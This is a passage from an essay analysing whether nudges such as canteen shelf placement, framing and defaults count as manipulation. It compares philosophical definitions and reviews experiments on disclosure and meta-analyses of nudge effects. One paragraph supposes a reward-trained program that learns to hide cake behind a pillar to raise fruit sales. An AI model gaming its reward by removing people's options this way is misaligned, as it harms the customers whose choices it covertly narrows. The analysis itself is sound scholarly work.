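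None of these criteria refers to an algorithm's time horizon. A negligence standard would probably classify all the feeds that anger the user in the example the same way, and the result would depend on how serious the harm was and whether the company should have foreseen it. Because the standard applies to the company's conduct, the company could be liable even if its software had no intent.

K.G.M.'s lawyers had to attack design rather than content because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that this relabels editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects and in effect makes the law largely ineffective. The objection is weaker for infinite scroll, which works the same way whatever the posts contain, than for the ranking in our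 example, which favours a provocative post over an ordinary one and so chooses between two things that people wrote.

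## Nudges toward healthy choices

Whoever arranges a canteen shelf decides what people see first, as does whoever ranks a feed. Suppose 100 people at a canteen each take either fruit or cake. Thirty look for the fruit wherever it is, 50 look for the cake, and 20 take whichever they see first. With cake at eye level, the canteen sells 30 pieces of fruit, and with fruit at eye level it sells 50. The prices are the same, and anyone who wants the other item can reach down for it, so either arrangement is a nudge.

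The manager puts the fruit at eye level because she wants people to eat better. The case has three variations:

- A different manager puts the cake there because it is more profitable, although he thinks his customers already eat too much of it.
- The first manager adds a sign saying that the fruit is at eye level because she wants people to eat more of it.
- A program decides what goes where. It tries out arrangements, earns a reward for each piece of fruit sold, and keeps whatever sells the most.

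### Fruit and cake on the same shelf

Both managers intend to influence the 20 undecided customers, since neither would have a reason to move the fruit or cake if those customers were going to take it anyway. Few customers know the reason for the placement, so the influence is covert by Carroll and colleagues' strict standard unless a sign explains it. It isn't covert in Leturc and Bonnet's logic, because neither manager tries to keep anyone from finding out. These definitions treat fruit and cake alike because they have no condition about what is good for the customer. Carroll and colleagues suggest that paternalistic nudges might be "beneficial manipulations", though they add that overriding people's deliberation could itself be a harm.

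Defining manipulation as bypassing reason doesn't distinguish the manager who puts fruit first from the one who puts cake first either. *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* (Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues, 2019) describes nudges as sparing people effortful thought. That description seems to fit even the strict reading of bypassing, on which behaviour needs no input from deliberation. But the 20 customers were going to take whatever they saw first, so neither manager had any deliberation to bypass.

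Noggle's account classifies the two managers differently because it judges each by their own ideals. The first thinks fruit deserves more attention than it gets, so drawing attention to it is not manipulation. The second manipulates customers by drawing their attention to cake that he thinks they should ignore. If he sincerely believed that cake was the better lunch, the same act would not be manipulation.

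Only Barnhill's definition refers to the customers' interests. It counts an influence as manipulation only if it makes them fall short of an ideal in a way that typically doesn't benefit them. Being at eye level is a poor reason to choose any food, so the 20 customers fall short of an ideal whether they take fruit or cake. Taking fruit on impulse is usually good for them and taking cake usually isn't, so only placing the cake at eye level meets the definition.

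This result depends on how we describe what the customers do. If we describe it as taking whatever is in front of them, then it is typically bad for them, since many shops put their most profitable products on the best shelf. Placing fruit in front of them then counts as manipulation too, like the nurse's flirting in Barnhill's own example.

### What the program gains

Kenton and colleagues wrote their definition for systems that produce text, but it extends easily to the program. If we grant that the 20 customers pay faulty attention to the shelf, the definition classifies the program's influence as manipulation, because the program benefits from the reward it earns when they take fruit.

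Whatever developers train a system to achieve counts as its benefit. The benefit would be selling cake if the developers had rewarded cake sales, and improving customers' health if they had rewarded lower blood pressure. This condition therefore can't distinguish promoting fruit from promoting cake, or a system that serves people from one that exploits them. It distinguishes only results that training rewards from accidental ones, as Kenton and colleagues intended.

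The condition makes more difference when the influencer is a person. A manager on a fixed salary may gain nothing when someone takes an apple, and if so, she doesn't meet the definition. Arranging the shelf the same way would then count as manipulation if the program did it, but not if she did.

| Version | Intent and concealment | Noggle | Barnhill | Kenton and colleagues, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
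| Manager promotes fruit | Yes | No | No | No, if she gains nothing |
| Manager promotes fruit, with a sign | No | No | No | No, if she gains nothing |
| Manager promotes cake for profit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program promotes fruit | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The table uses the strict standard of concealment and describes the customers as taking fruit or cake on impulse.

The program earns the same reward whether an apple is eaten or thrown away, which weakens any defense by its developers that fruit is good for people. It might also learn to sell 65 pieces of fruit by putting the cake behind a pillar, where 15 of the people who came for cake fail to find it. That would no longer be a nudge, because it in effect removes an option.

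### Whether benefit acquits

Few philosophers think that harm to the target is the only thing that can make manipulation wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that showing nudges benefit people therefore does not settle whether they are wrongfully manipulative. In one example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning. He may well have done the right thing, but it would have been better to find another way. That judgment is easiest to explain if the tactic was still manipulation and the benefit justified it.

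The same seems true of the canteen. A customer who has resolved to eat less cake may be glad of the new arrangement and still wish the manager had asked first. I would therefore treat benefit as a reason to permit some manipulation, not to deny that it is manipulation. If the definition included benefit, an auditor would also have to know what is good for each customer. Fruit at eye level does nothing for someone who already eats plenty of it, and might be bad for someone with an allergy.

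### Something has to be at eye level

Defenders of nudges argue that some influence is unavoidable. The manager has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate, its death rate, or both in some order. The defenders conclude that choosing an influence deliberately can't be manipulation if people will be influenced anyway.

The encyclopedia entry answers with a story. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview, and a rival for the job is in the same car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, so Jones takes the opportunity to bump his rival out the door just as it closes. The unavoidable bumping does not excuse this deliberate shove.

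A defender could reply that the cases differ because Jones could have stood still and let his rival reach the interview, while any arrangement the manager chooses will sway the 20 undecided customers. She could choose the arrangement by tossing a coin each morning, which would remove her intent and sell 40 pieces of fruit on an average day. But the arrangement would still sway just as many people, and it is hard to see how choosing it by coin toss would show them more respect.

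The defender is right that customers can't reasonably complain merely of having been influenced. But if the argument showed that promoting fruit wasn't manipulative, it would show the same about promoting cake, since the manager who promotes cake also has to put something at eye level. Position will always have some effect, but a manager who chooses a position for its effect still has to defend that choice.

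### Labels, frames and defaults

Some nudges only provide information. A calorie label gives customers a true and relevant belief, so it is hard to call manipulative on any account based on faulty mental states. It can still steer people through what it leaves out, because it draws attention to health and away from taste. This is a much milder problem than the chatbot's selection of facts about the business plan, since customers usually know how the food tastes.

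Framing presents the same information in different ways. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites research showing that patients are far more likely to consent to a treatment described by its survival rate than by its death rate. Suppose a patient who cares only about surviving would consent to an operation if told that 90 percent of people survive it, but refuse if told that 10 percent die. If his surgeon gives him the survival rate, that wording helps him when his chance of surviving without the operation is 85 percent, but harms him when it is 95 percent, because he then consents to an operation that lowers his chance.

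The surgeon uses the same true sentence and the same bias in both cases, so a definition based on the psychological mechanism classifies them the same way. A definition based on faulty mental states can distinguish them. On Renzo's account, even the first patient might be doing the right thing for the wrong reason. The surgeon could avoid most of this by giving both rates and comparing them with the patient's chances without the operation.

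A default is what happens if people do nothing, such as joining a pension scheme unless they opt out. Defaults can work for several reasons. People may take the default as a recommendation. It then resembles advice, and it misleads them if whoever set it only wanted their money. They may find changing it too much trouble, which is a slight form of pressure. Or they may never think about it, like the canteen customers who take whatever they see first. To classify a default, we therefore need to know why it works, especially whether it depends on people not noticing it.

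### Telling people about the nudge

The philosopher Luc Bovens thought that nudges "typically work best in the dark". He suggested that rearranging the food in a canteen might be less effective if students knew the reason. If he is right, telling people about a nudge would end the concealment but also remove much of the effect.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with hypothetical forms about medical care at the end of life. The forms had preselected answers, favouring either comfort or prolonging life, which people could change. Among participants who didn't know about the defaults, 46.9 percent chose comfort over specific treatments when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2 percent when prolonging life was. Among those warned in advance, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 percent. The gap was about 17 points without the warning and 10 with it, so the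 warning may have reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

The warning also told people that other participants had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to see theirs as a recommendation. The remaining effect therefore probably had another cause. People who learned of the default only after completing the first form then filled in a second one with nothing selected, and an 11-point difference remained. They may have come to agree with their earlier answers, but the default may have caused that agreement. The defaults had no effect on people's overall goal for their care, perhaps because most already firmly preferred comfort.

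In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students €10 each and asked how much they wanted to donate to a climate fund. Some students saw a default donation of €8, with or without a notice about the default.

| What participants saw | Average gift |
|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 |
| Default without a notice | €3.24 |
| Default, with a notice that it might influence them | €2.49 |
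| Default, with a notice that it was meant to encourage larger gifts | €2.92 |
| Default, with both notices | €2.85 |

The differences between the four default groups were not significant, but each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers call the result for the first notice inconclusive. Only about a fifth of those who saw the default without a notice gave exactly €8. Much of the default's effect came from getting more people to give something, so people weren't simply accepting it to save effort. The nudge also cost its targets money to benefit others, so it couldn't be excused as being good for the targets.

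Later studies mostly find that disclosing a nudge does little to weaken it. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, in *‘Fear of the Light’?*, combined 114 comparisons from 19 publications and found an average difference of 0.04 standard deviations in favour of disclosed nudges. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* reports that people were less likely to opt out of a default when whoever set it volunteered an explanation, and that people who received none could feel deceived. But 103 of the 114 comparisons concerned defaults, most were online, and only two came from field studies.

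Cheung and colleagues tested an arrangement closer to the canteen case at a take-away in a Dutch hospital. They moved fruit from behind the counter to a place beside the till, and weekly fruit sales rose from 90 pieces to 156. Total sales also rose that week, so fruit's share of combined fruit and confectionery sales is more informative. That share rose from 39 to 54 percent. When the researchers repeated the arrangement five weeks later with a sign saying "We help you make healthy choices", the take-away sold 164 pieces of fruit, and the share was again 54 percent.

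This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the fruit's share was still 53 percent in the four weeks between, when it was back behind the counter. Cheung and colleagues suggest that the effect may have carried over, but something other than the fruit's position could have caused the original rise. The sign gave the purpose but didn't mention that anyone had moved the fruit, and nobody checked whether customers read it.

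If nudges still work when disclosed, they don't work *only* because people are unaware of them, so they don't meet Strudler's condition for manipulation. A manager who explains her arrangement also falls outside the definitions that require concealment, but so would the manager who promotes cake, given an equally honest sign. Disclosure therefore doesn't separate helpful nudges from exploitative ones, and if nudges work despite it, it doesn't protect people much either. The American Marketing Association's *Managing Defaults* describes experiments with disclosed defaults and raises the question of how to protect consumers from defaults that aren't in their interests. David Hagmann, one of Loewenstein's co-authors, said in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that nudges are free of ethical concern only if the default is actually best for the individual.

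### How much nudges change

A large 2022 meta-analysis of nudges by Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022). If outcomes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who was nudged would do better than a randomly chosen person who wasn't about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if nudges had no effect.

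Researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and found a corrected average of 0.04, or about 51 percent on the same scale. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), another team's corrected average was about zero. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues cite work by DellaVigna and Linos that suggests nudges have smaller effects in applied settings than in laboratories.

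Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. The research blog Data Colada argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless, with or without a correction. A default on a form and a poster in a canteen may have little in common, so neither 0.43 nor 0.04 is a good prediction of our shelf's effect.

Language models can now write nudges for individual people. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a model wrote personal explanations for product recommendations, using framing and information about what other people choose. Both techniques still influenced choices. The researchers had selected them in advance, so the study doesn't show what a model would do if it could find its own. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), a five-week trial with 233 residents of a Beijing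 university, the system updated its messages about electricity and hot water based on each person's profile and past interactions. One sign is enough to explain a shelf's arrangement to everyone, but messages that differ between people and keep changing would be much harder to explain.

The target of a nudge may also be a machine. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites evidence that AI agents are more susceptible than people to nudges designed for people. The arrangement of a menu may therefore influence an agent ordering lunch for a customer more than it would influence the customer herself.

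A nudge with a weak effect can still be manipulation, though it may manipulate fewer people. Suppose only 2 of the 100 canteen customers take whatever they see first, so that moving the fruit raises sales from 30 to 32. Under a definition that requires a response, at most two people are manipulated each day, but each of those cases is classified as before. Noggle's account covers attempts, so the manager who promotes cake is still acting manipulatively even if nobody takes more of it. However, if moving the fruit hardly changes what people eat, the manager can't justify the move by claiming large health benefits.
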